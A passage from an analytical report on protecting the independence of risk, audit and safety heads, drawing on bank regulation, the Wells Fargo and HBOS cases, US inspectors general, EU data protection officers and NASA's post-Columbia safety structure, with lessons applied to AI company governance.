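Bank regulators leave less to negotiation and apply many of the same protections to the chief risk officer, who belongs to the second line. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national regulators adopt, issued its *Corporate governance principles for banks* in 2015. Under them, the board or its risk committee approves the chief risk officer's appointment, and reviews and approves the officer's performance, pay and budget. The officer must have direct access to the board. Internal audit reports primarily to the board or its audit committee, which selects the head of internal audit and oversees their performance.

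The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidelines for large banks in 2014, known as the heightened standards. They place the heads of risk and audit one level below the chief executive and give them unrestricted access to the board. The board or the relevant committee approves their appointment and annual pay. The chief executive may still oversee the head of risk's daily work and the head of audit's administrative affairs. The guidelines are stronger on pay than the IIA's rule.

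The UK relies more on personal responsibility. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in 2016, the head of internal audit and the chief risk officer need a regulator's approval before they start. The bank must also make a named non-executive director, normally the chair of the audit committee, responsible for safeguarding the independence of internal audit, and another responsible for that of the risk function. Regulators can take action against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In most boardrooms, directors support independent audit but no one director is accountable for it. The British rule gives one director a personal reason to ask awkward questions, and a company in any industry could adopt the same practice without waiting for a regulator.

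| Rules | Who decides on the appointment | Who decides on pay | Other protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIA standards (audit) | The board authorises it | Management, with input from the board | Annual confirmation of independence |
| Basel principles (risk) | The board or its risk committee | The board or its risk committee | Direct access to the board |
| OCC heightened standards (risk and audit) | The board or the relevant committee | The board or the relevant committee | A rank one level below the chief executive |
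| UK senior managers regime (risk and audit) | The bank, with a regulator's approval | Not covered by the regime | A named director answers for independence |

The American rules may soon cover far fewer banks. They now apply mainly to banks with average assets of at least $50 billion, but in December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion. According to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*, the number of organisations covered would fall from 31 to five. KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026) counts individual banks and gives a fall from 38 to eight. The OCC also asked whether to remove or adjust some risk management and internal audit roles. By early September 2026 it had not listed a final version among its rules for the year, so the 2014 guidelines still stood.

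In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC adopted a rule directing supervisors to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. The rule does not cover enforcement against individuals, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026). Supervisors may now have less reason to criticise a bank for a badly designed reporting line, though they can still pursue an auditor personally for poor work.

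### Evidence on reporting lines

The most direct evidence comes from *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012), which compared the share returns and return on equity of US banks in 2007 and 2008 by whether the chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive. It controlled for features such as the size and independence of the board and the chief executive's shareholding. Banks where the chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better, which in most cases meant that they lost less. The usual measures of good governance mostly had no relation to performance, or even a negative one, so the reporting-line result can't simply reflect good governance as those measures define it.

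In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built a risk management index for 72 large US bank holding companies. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned a large amount relative to the chief executive, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller share-price losses on their worst days during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. However, the index mostly measures the chief risk officer's rank and pay, so the study supports giving the post high standing more than it supports any particular reporting line.

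For internal audit, the closest evidence is *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016) by Abbott, Daugherty, Parker and Peters. They surveyed heads of internal audit about the 2009 financial year, received 189 usable responses and compared the answers with the quality of the companies' published accounts. Internal audit was associated with better accounts only where the team was both independent and competent. A company that moves its auditors' reporting line to the board but staffs the team with people who can't follow the technical work should therefore expect little from the change. This applies especially to AI companies, because few experienced auditors know how engineers train and test models.

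None of these studies assigned reporting lines at random, so they can't show that the reporting line caused the better results. A cautious bank may both give its risk officer access to the board and make fewer reckless loans because cautious people run it. If so, changing the reporting line at a reckless bank might make little difference. Ellul and Yerramilli reduce this problem by measuring the index a year before the outcome, but a bank's caution can easily last longer than a year. A safety team needs to know whether an auditor found a serious problem and whether anyone listened, which share returns and accounting quality don't measure. The two banking studies also rely heavily on one crisis, in which banks that had taken less risk were bound to look better.

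The evidence on pressure casts doubt on the value of a line to the board. *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (Rittenberg and Miller, 2015) is the source of the North American survey in which more than half of the heads of audit reported being told to omit or modify an important finding. The profession's standards already called for a functional line to the board at the time. But the survey did not compare otherwise similar organisations with and without such a line. The pressure might have been worse without it, or auditors with a secure line might simply have been more willing to report pressure. On balance, the studies make a line to the board a sensible choice, but they do not provide a good estimate of how much it helps.

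### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo had most of the right structure. Its chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee, regularly attended board and committee meetings, and ran a department of about 1,100 people. While he was there, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) describes how the auditors dealt with the problem, giving a rare view inside an audit department with a direct line to the board.

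Julian had information about the misconduct. In 2013 he read newspaper articles about it and raised it as a risk at a management committee, which he attended as a non-voting member. From 2014 to 2016, that committee's reports almost always rated sales conduct as a high risk and among the bank's five highest. Other committees sent him figures on internal investigations.

Most of the misconduct that concerned the OCC took place in the bank's more than 6,000 branches. Julian cited 2014 audits to the audit committee as covering sales conduct, but they covered telephone and online sales instead. Another audit that year examined pay incentives without assessing whether the sales goals were reasonable. In 2015 the team finally planned an audit of how branches opened accounts, which was meant to include sales practices. The auditors removed sales practices from its scope in October.

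The audit committee did not find out about the change, and Julian told the directors in his reports of July 2015, November 2015 and February 2016 that the audit would focus on "account opening and sales practices". He testified that he only learned of the change in March 2016. The OCC replied that he had known since May 2015 that the change might happen, and that he should have either made sure the audit covered the subject or planned another one. In 2016 the department committed many hours to sales practices, but still did not test how branches opened accounts. When the scandal broke in September, Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say the team had tested for such activity, but "I don't think we did".

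In a May 2015 email, the bank's lawyers described Julian as under significant pressure from the audit committee to take a leading role on sales practices. The directors had asked for the right work and believed for months that they were getting it. The OCC's charges concerned the auditors' own planning and reporting, not orders from the chief executive. A reporting line can protect an auditor who wants to tell the board something, but it does little when the auditor has not done the work or does not know that his own staff have cut it back.

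A board could guard against this without much effort by keeping a list of the organisation's highest risks and the audit that covers each one, and requiring the head of audit to report within days if anyone removes one of those risks from an audit's scope. At an AI company, an audit of model releases might start out covering the decision to release and end up covering only the paperwork. Directors who saw only a list of audit titles would not notice, because the title would stay the same. It would also help if the committee heard directly from someone other than the head of audit. At Wells Fargo, the head of corporate investigations told the auditors in 2013 that sales integrity was his biggest concern. A short annual meeting between him and the directors might have been more useful than another summary from the audit department.

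Readers should be careful about assigning blame in this case, because it ended in settlements far smaller than the penalties first imposed, and no court ruled on the appeal. The OCC opened the case in January 2020, seeking $2 million from Julian and $500,000 from Paul McLinko, who led the audits of the branch business. In January 2025, the Comptroller ordered them to pay $7 million and $1.5 million, and both men appealed to a federal court. On 25 April 2025, the OCC (2025) announced settlements of $100,000 for Julian, about 1.4% of his earlier penalty, and $50,000 for McLinko, along with orders restricting their future conduct.

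Julian disputes the OCC's account in American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, saying that he fully performed his duties and that the agency targeted him to distract from its own failures. The OCC admitted in 2017 that it had been too slow to act on the bank's sales practices. In May 2015, one of its examiners wrote that the problem was management, not audit coverage, and that the agency was giving management "a 'free ride'" by concentrating on the auditors. The OCC maintains that its action was fully supported.

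The examiner made a fair point in the email about who was most to blame. Auditors did not set the sales goals, and an agency that punishes them heavily may be too lenient with the people who did. But the examiner wrote the email five months before the team cut back the branch audit, so it can't excuse what happened afterwards. The evidence that the audits did not test account opening in branches, and that the committee heard that they did, comes largely from the bank's own documents and from testimony by Julian and McLinko. Those two facts are enough to support the lesson about reporting lines, whether or not the fines were fair.

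Julian's departure also raises doubt about how much the line to the board protected him. He told American Banker that he spent about a year on paid leave, and that Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in October 2019, then decided Julian should retire. The bank declined to comment. If Julian is right, the chief executive in practice made a decision that the OCC's guidelines assign to the board, so the rules on dismissal need as much care as those on appointment.

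### Does a line to the board isolate auditors?

A chief executive could reasonably object that these arrangements isolate auditors from the rest of the organization. Staff may see the head of audit as the directors' informant and stop inviting the head to meetings where people discuss problems early. Directors who see the head a few times a year also can't easily tell whether a complaint about an audit comes from a guilty manager or from one whose audit was badly run. A chief executive who works with the head every week can judge this better.

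The objection is a good reason to keep the administrative line and to ask managers for their opinions, but a much weaker reason to give the chief executive control over pay or appointment. An auditor can attend executive meetings, use the same offices and talk to engineers every day while the board decides the auditor's bonus. Before the annual appraisal, the chair of the audit committee can collect written comments from the chief executive and a few managers, and discuss any criticism with the head of the function. This takes the directors several hours a year, which does not seem excessive for one of the few people whose job is to tell them when management is wrong.

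The Wells Fargo case also suggests that closeness to the business doesn't guarantee good auditing. McLinko sat on the branch business's own risk and fraud committees and received regular figures on misconduct there, yet the OCC found that he had failed to maintain his independence from that business. This is one disputed case, and plenty of auditors presumably sit on such committees without losing their judgment. But nothing in it suggests that reporting to the board had cut the auditors off from what was happening in the business.

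A company can reduce the risk of isolation by writing access into the charter. The head of audit could have a seat on the main risk committee and receive its papers at the same time as everyone else. The seat should be non-voting because a head who helps make a decision can't later audit it impartially. The team could also recruit some people from the business, provided they don't audit work they were recently responsible for. This would help the team build the competence that Abbott and colleagues found auditors need alongside independence.

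The objection is strongest when the chief executive has already turned against the function. No charter can stop executives from settling matters over dinner and using the official meeting as a formality. The head of audit may notice this only indirectly, when decisions start reaching the committee without real discussion. The head should then promptly report it to the audit committee as a restriction on access, rather than wait for the annual confirmation. The directors can ask the chief executive for an explanation and ask to see how the decisions were made.

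## Protecting the head of the function from removal

A head of audit who tells the directors that executives are bypassing a committee can expect the chief executive to consider replacing them. The board's role in appointing the head matters little if the chief executive can later remove that person, which is roughly what David Julian says happened to him at Wells Fargo. Removal protection is any rule that makes such a dismissal harder. It keeps some heads in their jobs after they report a problem, but its larger benefit is probably that more of them report problems.

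### How the risk of dismissal affects reporting

Suppose the head of safety at an invented AI company discovers that a product team skipped an important test. She wants the board to know, but the chief executive may dismiss her for telling it. If she measures everything in years of her pay, she reports when

chance of dismissal × cost of dismissal < value of reporting

Losing her job would cost the head of the function 2 years' pay, counting time out of work and forfeited shares. She would give up half a year's pay to get the problem in front of the board. If the chance of dismissal is 40%, the expected cost of reporting is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 years' pay, so she keeps quiet. She reports if the chance is 10%, because the expected cost falls to 0.2 years' pay.

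Her decision changes at 25%, where both sides equal 0.5. A rule that cuts the chance of dismissal from 40% to 30% does not change her decision, although a further cut to 20% would. This is a good reason to judge protections together, since two rules that each look useless alone may work in combination. The company can also reduce the cost of dismissal. If her contract guarantees a year's pay when she is out of a job, the cost falls to 1, and she reports even at 40%.

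The model leaves out several factors. A head who stays silent may lose the job anyway, so only the extra risk from reporting should count. Silence can also lead to penalties if the problem comes out later, as in the OCC's case against Julian. Dismissal isn't the only punishment, and a head can soften or delay a finding instead of reporting it fully or not at all. The value of reporting depends on whether she thinks the board will act. A chief executive who influences the appointment may prefer candidates who put a low value on reporting, in which case no realistic protection will lead them to report much.

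The head of the function also has to guess how likely she is to be dismissed. One well-publicised dismissal elsewhere could lead many people in similar jobs to think their own dismissal is more likely, even if the rules on their own removal haven't changed.

### Six protections, from weakest to strongest

The order here is rough, because a modest rule that somebody enforces can protect a head better than a strong one that nobody does.

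A rule requiring notice with reasons makes the chief executive tell the board in writing, some weeks before the head of the function leaves, why the head is being removed. The delay prevents an overnight dismissal and gives the head time to hand over unfinished findings. The rule doesn't stop a determined chief executive, who can give a vague reason or skip the notice if there is no penalty for doing so.

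A board consent rule prevents the chief executive from dismissing the head of the function without the directors' approval. EU banking law gives this protection to the head of risk at a bank. However, the directors may approve a dismissal because they don't want a fight over one employee, and a chief executive may avoid the vote by calling the move a promotion or a transfer. *Are Boards Negligent When Internal Audit Heads Are Hired and Fired?* (Chambers, 2021) describes companies where management kept moving people out of the top audit job until it found someone it thought it could control. Chambers, a former president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, therefore wants the audit committee heavily involved in transfers as well as dismissals.

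American courts have recently tested a consent rule at Voice of America, a US government-funded broadcaster. In 2021, after the head of its parent agency had dismissed several network leaders, Congress required a separate seven-member board to approve any such removal. RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit* (2026) reports that agency officials tried in summer 2025 to reassign the broadcaster's director, Michael Abramowitz, to a management job in North Carolina. When he declined, the agency told him that it had removed him, though it had not asked the board for approval.

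Abramowitz, the director of Voice of America, sued and won, and in November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the order keeping him in his job. Removing him required a board's approval, but the board lacked a quorum because President Trump had dismissed six of its seven members in 2025. In Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Adler objects that the ruling leaves the president with no practical way to replace the director. He expects the administration to seek further review.

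The rule required the board to approve any removal, so nobody could be removed while the board was empty. If the rule had instead let a dismissal go ahead unless the board objected within a month, an empty board could not have stopped one. A company should therefore require its board to vote in favor of a removal before it takes effect. The protection could still disappear if the president fills the vacant seats with people who will vote his way, and a founder who controls a company's board can do the same much faster.

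The Basel principles say that a bank should discuss the reasons for removing its chief risk officer with its supervisor, and should generally announce the removal publicly. A chief executive can persuade the directors over several private conversations, but has less influence over a supervisor, who can also interview the departing officer. A bank that wants to avoid this scrutiny usually negotiates an exit, in which it reports a resignation and both sides say nothing more. Even a supervisor that receives an accurate explanation may do nothing.

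A fixed-term contract sets the date on which the job ends, so the head of the function doesn't have to earn another year every year. If the term is renewable, the head has a reason to please the chief executive as the end approaches. A fixed term also does little without limits on early dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his. The Comptroller General, who runs the US Congress's audit office, is better protected. The term is fifteen years and not renewable, and early removal requires impeachment or an act of Congress on listed grounds.

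If the head of the function can be dismissed only for cause, the employer must show misconduct, incapacity or some other serious ground, normally after the head has had a chance to answer. Disagreement with a finding isn't enough. A hostile employer can still search the head's expenses for a minor breach, or abolish the post and argue that this isn't a dismissal.

The dismissal of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor and James Comey's daughter, shows how slowly protection from removal can work. She did not head an oversight function, but she had the kind of protection such a head might want. In *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, Judge Furman (2026) explains that the law allowed her removal only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", and only after notice and an opportunity to respond. The Justice Department dismissed her by email in July 2025 without either.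 According to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*, the department admitted that she had received "outstanding" ratings from 2019 to 2024. Furman ruled in her favour in October 2026, fifteen months after the email, and ordered back pay until December 2025, when she had accepted another job. She also won formal reinstatement, but somebody else had long since taken over her cases.

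**A ban on dismissal for doing the job.** This rule forbids the employer from punishing the head for carrying out the function's duties, whatever business reasons it offers. It is the most direct answer to retaliation, but the head has to prove the employer's motive, and few employers record that they dismissed someone over an unwelcome report. The ban works much better alongside a for-cause rule, which requires the employer to prove it had a proper reason for the dismissal, so the head's case no longer depends on proving motive.

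All six protections cover formal removal, but a chief executive can get rid of a head or make the job pointless in other ways. The people drafting the rules should expect at least four of these.

| Way round the protection | How it works | A clause that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | The company abolishes the post, merges it with another or moves the head elsewhere | Count abolition, merger, demotion and transfer as removal |
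| Starved budget | The head keeps the title but loses the staff and money | Require the board's approval for cuts during the year |
| Acting replacement | The chief executive suspends the head, or leaves the post vacant, and picks a temporary successor | Let the board choose the acting head, from inside the function and for a limited period |
| Negotiated exit | The head resigns in return for money and a promise of silence | Have directors meet the head alone before any settlement, and allow continued disclosure to the board and regulators |

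The head's staff need separate rules, as AI safety researchers who have lost their jobs can confirm.

### US inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside US federal departments and investigate them. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes them as independent, nonpartisan officials who aim to prevent and detect waste, fraud and abuse. At the largest departments, the president appoints them with the Senate's approval and can remove them for any reason. Their main protection is therefore notice with reasons, the weakest of the six.

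An earlier version of this rule was easy for a president to satisfy. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* records that in 2020 Trump gave Congress advance notice each time he removed a permanent inspector general, but explained only that he no longer had confidence in the official. Law & Crime reports that Congress responded in 2022 by requiring the president to give both houses the "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", at least 30 days before a removal. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the same duty applies to transfers, so a president cannot avoid it by moving an inspector general to another post.

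Four days after he returned to office in January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without the required notice or reasons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* describes a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", after which the departments cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. Eight of the inspectors sued in February, arguing that the dismissals had no legal effect and that they still held their posts.

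In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes agreed that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law when he fired the inspectors general, but she refused to reinstate them. According to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025), she reasoned that Trump could restore them to their posts, send Congress the required letter and lawfully remove them 30 days later. She did not think that losing those 30 days was irreparable harm that justified an injunction. She also postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court ruled in a related case.

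This follows fairly naturally from a law that regulates how the president dismisses inspectors but doesn't limit the reasons. Thirty days' notice might have given the inspectors enough time to finish a report or brief a congressional committee, but losing that time harms the public more than the inspectors, who were the ones suing. A company can avoid this problem by stating in its rules that a dismissal without proper notice has no effect, and that the head of the function keeps their pay and access to systems until the directors have received the reasons and the notice period has ended. Continued access is important because an auditor who loses it immediately can't show the directors much afterwards.

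In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in the related case, Trump v. Slaughter, that Congress could not bar the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to reach dozens of similar agencies, but notes that the court did not decide how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials whom department heads appoint. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes this as a narrow ruling about the administration's failure to let a governor argue her case.

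Slaughter does not settle the inspectors' claim, because their law restricts the procedure for removing them but not the grounds. It probably still helps the government, because its lawyers had argued that even these limits intrude on the president's constitutional power. In July 2026 Reyes set a timetable for both sides to prepare requests for judgment without a trial. The Comey and Abramowitz rulings favoured protection for lower-ranking officials, but neither is likely to settle the question. CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* reported that another appeals court was due to consider the dismissal of two immigration judges that autumn.

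Most of this argument doesn't apply to companies, because it comes from the part of the US Constitution that gives executive power to the president, and a chief executive has no equivalent constitutional power. Most American employees work at will, so their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, but a contract can change that. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules and supermajority votes as ways Congress might still limit a president's control of agencies. A company could use similar rules, for example by requiring two-thirds of its non-executive directors to approve the removal of its head of safety.

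Trump later replaced the acting heads of three inspectors' offices, which the law allowed as long as each replacement already worked for an inspector general. One of the people he replaced was René Rocque at the Education Department, who told Congress that officials there were obstructing an investigation into staff cuts. Cheryl Mason, the new permanent inspector general at Veterans Affairs, had been a senior adviser to the secretary whose department she would now investigate. The Senate confirmed her, so a second body's approval did not guarantee much independence from the secretary.

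Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, found that the inspectors general of cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, cites a finding by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, that the average inspector general's office in a cabinet department had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024. The loss of staff could explain much of the fall in reports, even if the remaining inspectors are no less courageous. A trivial audit also counts the same as one that embarrasses a minister. The figures are consistent with weaker oversight, but they don't show how much of it the dismissals caused.

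In a starker case, Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* reports that Pulte, the director of the housing finance regulator, moved to cut its inspector general's budget by more than 60%. The office's staff told Congress that they would lose 70–80% of their colleagues and stop nearly all criminal investigations. The office's acting head, Joe Allen, had earlier sent prosecutors material from an inquiry that concerned Pulte, and was then reportedly asked to step down. Talking Points Memo is a strongly critical outlet and treats the cut as retaliation, which is an inference about Pulte's motive. Whatever the motive, a rule about removing the head of an office does not protect its budget from a cut of that size.

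### Data protection officers in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. Under Article 38(3), the employer may not give the officer instructions about these tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports to the highest level of management. Regulators can fine a company that breaks these rules up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on dismissed officers suing.

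The ban covers penalties as well as dismissal, which makes it harder to punish an officer with a smaller bonus. But it applies only to retaliation for the officer's work, so an employer that can point to an unrelated reason, such as a reorganisation, can dismiss the officer without breaking Article 38(3). German law closes much of this gap. A company that has to appoint an officer can end that person's employment only for "just cause", meaning a reason so serious that the employer can't reasonably be expected to wait out a normal notice period.

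In July 2018, the German company Leistritz gave notice to its head of legal affairs, who had also been its data protection officer since February, and explained that it was outsourcing both kinds of work. German courts held that the reorganisation was not just cause, which German law requires for dismissing a data protection officer. Leistritz argued that this law went further than the GDPR allowed, and the Federal Labour Court asked the EU Court of Justice to decide. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 (Leistritz, C-534/20) that a country may require just cause even for a dismissal that has nothing to do with the officer's tasks.

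Under the GDPR alone, the officer would have had to show that the outsourcing was a response to data protection work, while the company held most of the evidence. The German rule did not require anyone to establish the motives of Leistritz's managers. The case illustrates why a for-cause rule and a ban on retaliation belong together.

The Court of Justice also limited the protection. Countries can make dismissal difficult, but their rules must not undermine the aims of the GDPR. A rule would do so if it prevented the dismissal of an officer who no longer had the necessary professional qualities or did not carry out the tasks properly.

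X-FAB Dresden, case C-453/21, concerned another proper ground for removal, a conflict of interest. X-FAB's data protection officer also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. In 2017 the company removed him as data protection officer at the request of the data protection authority of the state of Thuringia. He remained an employee and argued that he still held the post. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that an officer has a conflict if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer would then be checking their own decisions. It left the German courts to decide whether this applied to X-FAB's officer. Later that year the Federal Labour Court ruled for X-FAB, finding that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with the post.

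The two cases give a company usable grounds for removing the head of an oversight function: lack of the necessary competence, failure to do the work, and a conflict of interest that the head can't or won't end. The company would have to add serious misconduct, such as fraud. Saving money or reorganising would not be grounds for removal. A chief executive could abuse the conflict ground by giving the head of safety some product responsibilities and then complaining about the conflict. The company should therefore have to remove the extra duties first and dismiss the head only if that fails.

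The EU's own institutions have stricter rules for their data protection officers, who serve renewable terms of three to five years. An institution can dismiss an officer early only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside regulator, consents. Together, these rules address most of the weaknesses each has on its own, but an officer who wants a second term still has a reason to please the institution.

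### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large UK bank, until he lost his job at the end of 2004. He said that the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him for warning the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its controls had not kept up with its sales culture. His successor came from a sales job and, according to Moore, had never managed risk. Moore brought a claim under whistleblower protection law, and HBOS settled it on confidential terms.

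The public heard his account only in February 2009, when he gave written evidence to the House of Commons Treasury Committee. By then HBOS had come close to collapse, and Lloyds TSB had taken it over with the help of public money. Crosby had become deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, which regulated the bank. He said the allegations had no merit, and resigned from the regulator the next day.

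HBOS said that Moore had lost his post because it had reorganised its risk functions, not because of his warnings. The bank had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate his allegations, and KPMG reported in 2005 that it had found no evidence to support the main ones. KPMG considered the bank's changes appropriate and recorded colleagues' complaints about Moore's behaviour in meetings. The regulator accepted KPMG's conclusions.

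KPMG's review deserves some weight because its staff saw documents and interviewed people soon after the events. But KPMG was also HBOS's external auditor, so it earned large fees from the company it was judging. Its findings may still be right, but the review has much the same weakness as the inquiry by Scott Morrison's chief of staff.

In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that successive heads of risk at HBOS had lacked experience in the field and that the group's risk function had low status, which fits Moore's complaint about his successor. However, the bank's heaviest losses came from corporate lending, while much of Moore's work had concerned how the retail business sold its products. The bank's collapse also cannot establish why he lost his job, because a bank with poor risk management can still dismiss a particular risk manager for an honest reason.

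HBOS described Moore's removal as part of a reorganisation, and the dispute ended in a negotiated exit. As a result, the argument stayed out of public view for more than four years, during which new directors and investors could not weigh Moore's warning. Under a German-style rule, the bank would have had to prove that reorganising its risk functions was a serious enough reason to end his employment. It would probably have failed on the reasoning of the German courts in the Leistritz case, and nobody would have needed to decide whether Moore's or Crosby's account of Crosby's motives was correct.

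Two simpler rules would also have helped. The non-executive directors could have chosen a reviewer that did no other work for the bank, and made sure that any settlement left Moore free to speak to regulators and future directors. Before an AI company and its departing head of safety sign a settlement with a large payment and a broad promise of silence, the directors should ask the head in person whether they have any complaints.

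### Who holds a protected head to account?

A chief executive may reasonably worry that a protected head of oversight is accountable to nobody. Some heads of oversight are careless, pursue personal quarrels, or take six months over a review that should take two weeks. A false finding can damage an innocent manager's career. If the company cannot easily dismiss the head of oversight, that person may be as unaccountable as a chief executive without oversight.

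The rules in this section mostly move the removal decision from the chief executive to somebody else and restrict the reasons for it. All of them leave some way to remove a bad head, but the difficult part is making sure that whoever decides actually examines complaints about the head.

Complaints against US inspectors general and their senior staff go to the Integrity Committee, which consists largely of other inspectors general. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025. They produced 460 cases for review, or fewer than 3%, and 15 completed investigation reports. Many of the rest may have been baseless or sent to the wrong place, so the low rate is not in itself a failing. But GAO found that the committee had not consistently checked the initial decisions to set complaints aside,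 and that it often missed its deadlines. GAO made eight recommendations, and the inspectors' council accepted all of them.

In *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* (2026), Republicans on the House Oversight Committee pressed the council over what they called significant failures. A separate bill would abolish the council, and a group of nonprofits opposed that bill in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). The administration had already put the council's funding on hold in 2025, according to Newhouse's *Who watches the watchdogs?* (2026). These failures look like ordinary ones, such as missed deadlines and poor records, and better procedures seem a more proportionate answer than abolition.

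Letting the leader dismiss inspectors freely would not solve the problem either, because a leader has much more reason to dismiss an inspector who investigates too much than one who investigates too little. Katz and Alms report that, according to three people familiar with the matter, Mason delayed her office's move for months because she wanted a private bathroom. If the account is right, this is the kind of spending question inspectors general investigate at other offices. Trump could have removed her at any time, but that evidently did not deter her. She also chairs the council to which the Integrity Committee belongs.

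A fairly simple procedure can protect the head of the function better. Suppose the chief executive believes that the head of safety is incompetent. He sends a written complaint to the chair of the audit committee, with a copy to the head. The committee hires a reviewer who does no other work for the company. The reviewer examines a sample of the head's reports, interviews the managers concerned, and reports within a month. The head replies, and the non-executive directors then vote and record their reasons, whatever they decide. The head stays in post throughout unless the directors find an immediate danger, such as the destruction of evidence. If they do, the head's deputy takes over with full access and the same budget.

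The company should also examine the head's work when nobody has complained, because the people he is supposed to check will rarely complain that he is lax. The IIA already requires an outside assessment of internal audit at least every five years, and a head of safety could undergo the same. A single term of five or six years would also help, because a mediocre head would leave at the end of it without anyone having to prove a case against him.

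This procedure will sometimes keep a poor head in place for a few months longer than the chief executive would like, and the company may put up with slow reviews and some bad advice in that time. If the chief executive could dismiss the head acting alone, the company would avoid this delay, but the directors would have no way to tell whether the dismissed head had been good or poor at the job.

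## Money, access and the power to stop work

A head of safety whom nobody can dismiss still needs staff, data and some power over the decisions she reviews.

### NASA's safety staff and the programmes that paid them

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident to NASA's culture and structure as much as to the foam. Part of the problem was how the agency paid its safety staff.

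NASA's shuttle programme largely funded the safety offices that supported it. A programme's budget affected how much safety work it could buy from a NASA centre, so safety experts relied on funding from the managers whose work they checked. The shuttle programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had one safety staff member.

This arrangement could do damage without anyone making a threat. The board thought worries about cost and schedule could easily influence safety discussions without anyone intending it. Safety staff could either approve the programme's analysis or argue against colleagues who nearly always had more information and more analysts. The safety staff were largely silent during Columbia's last flight.

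After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, asked NASA for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created a headquarters office within months, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency, and the staff who did that work still depended on the programmes for money. GAO recommended central funding for this reason in 1990, but NASA did not adopt it, and the problem remained in 2003.

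The board recommended two separate bodies. A technical authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant a waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting one of them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The headquarters safety office would take charge of the shuttle's safety staff and have its own resources.

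Whoever grants waivers decides how strict the rules are in practice. NASA's list included 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them, about 77%, had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. In Warwick's report for FlightGlobal, board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

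NASA first gave the new role to its chief engineer, who delegated decisions about particular systems to specialists known as warrant holders. Under Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in 2005, the agency moved most of this work to senior engineers at its centres. It now has three technical authorities, covering engineering, safety, and health and medicine. It pays the people in these roles independently of the programmes. A project manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs the consent of the authority responsible for it. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes up both chains of command and can reach the administrator.

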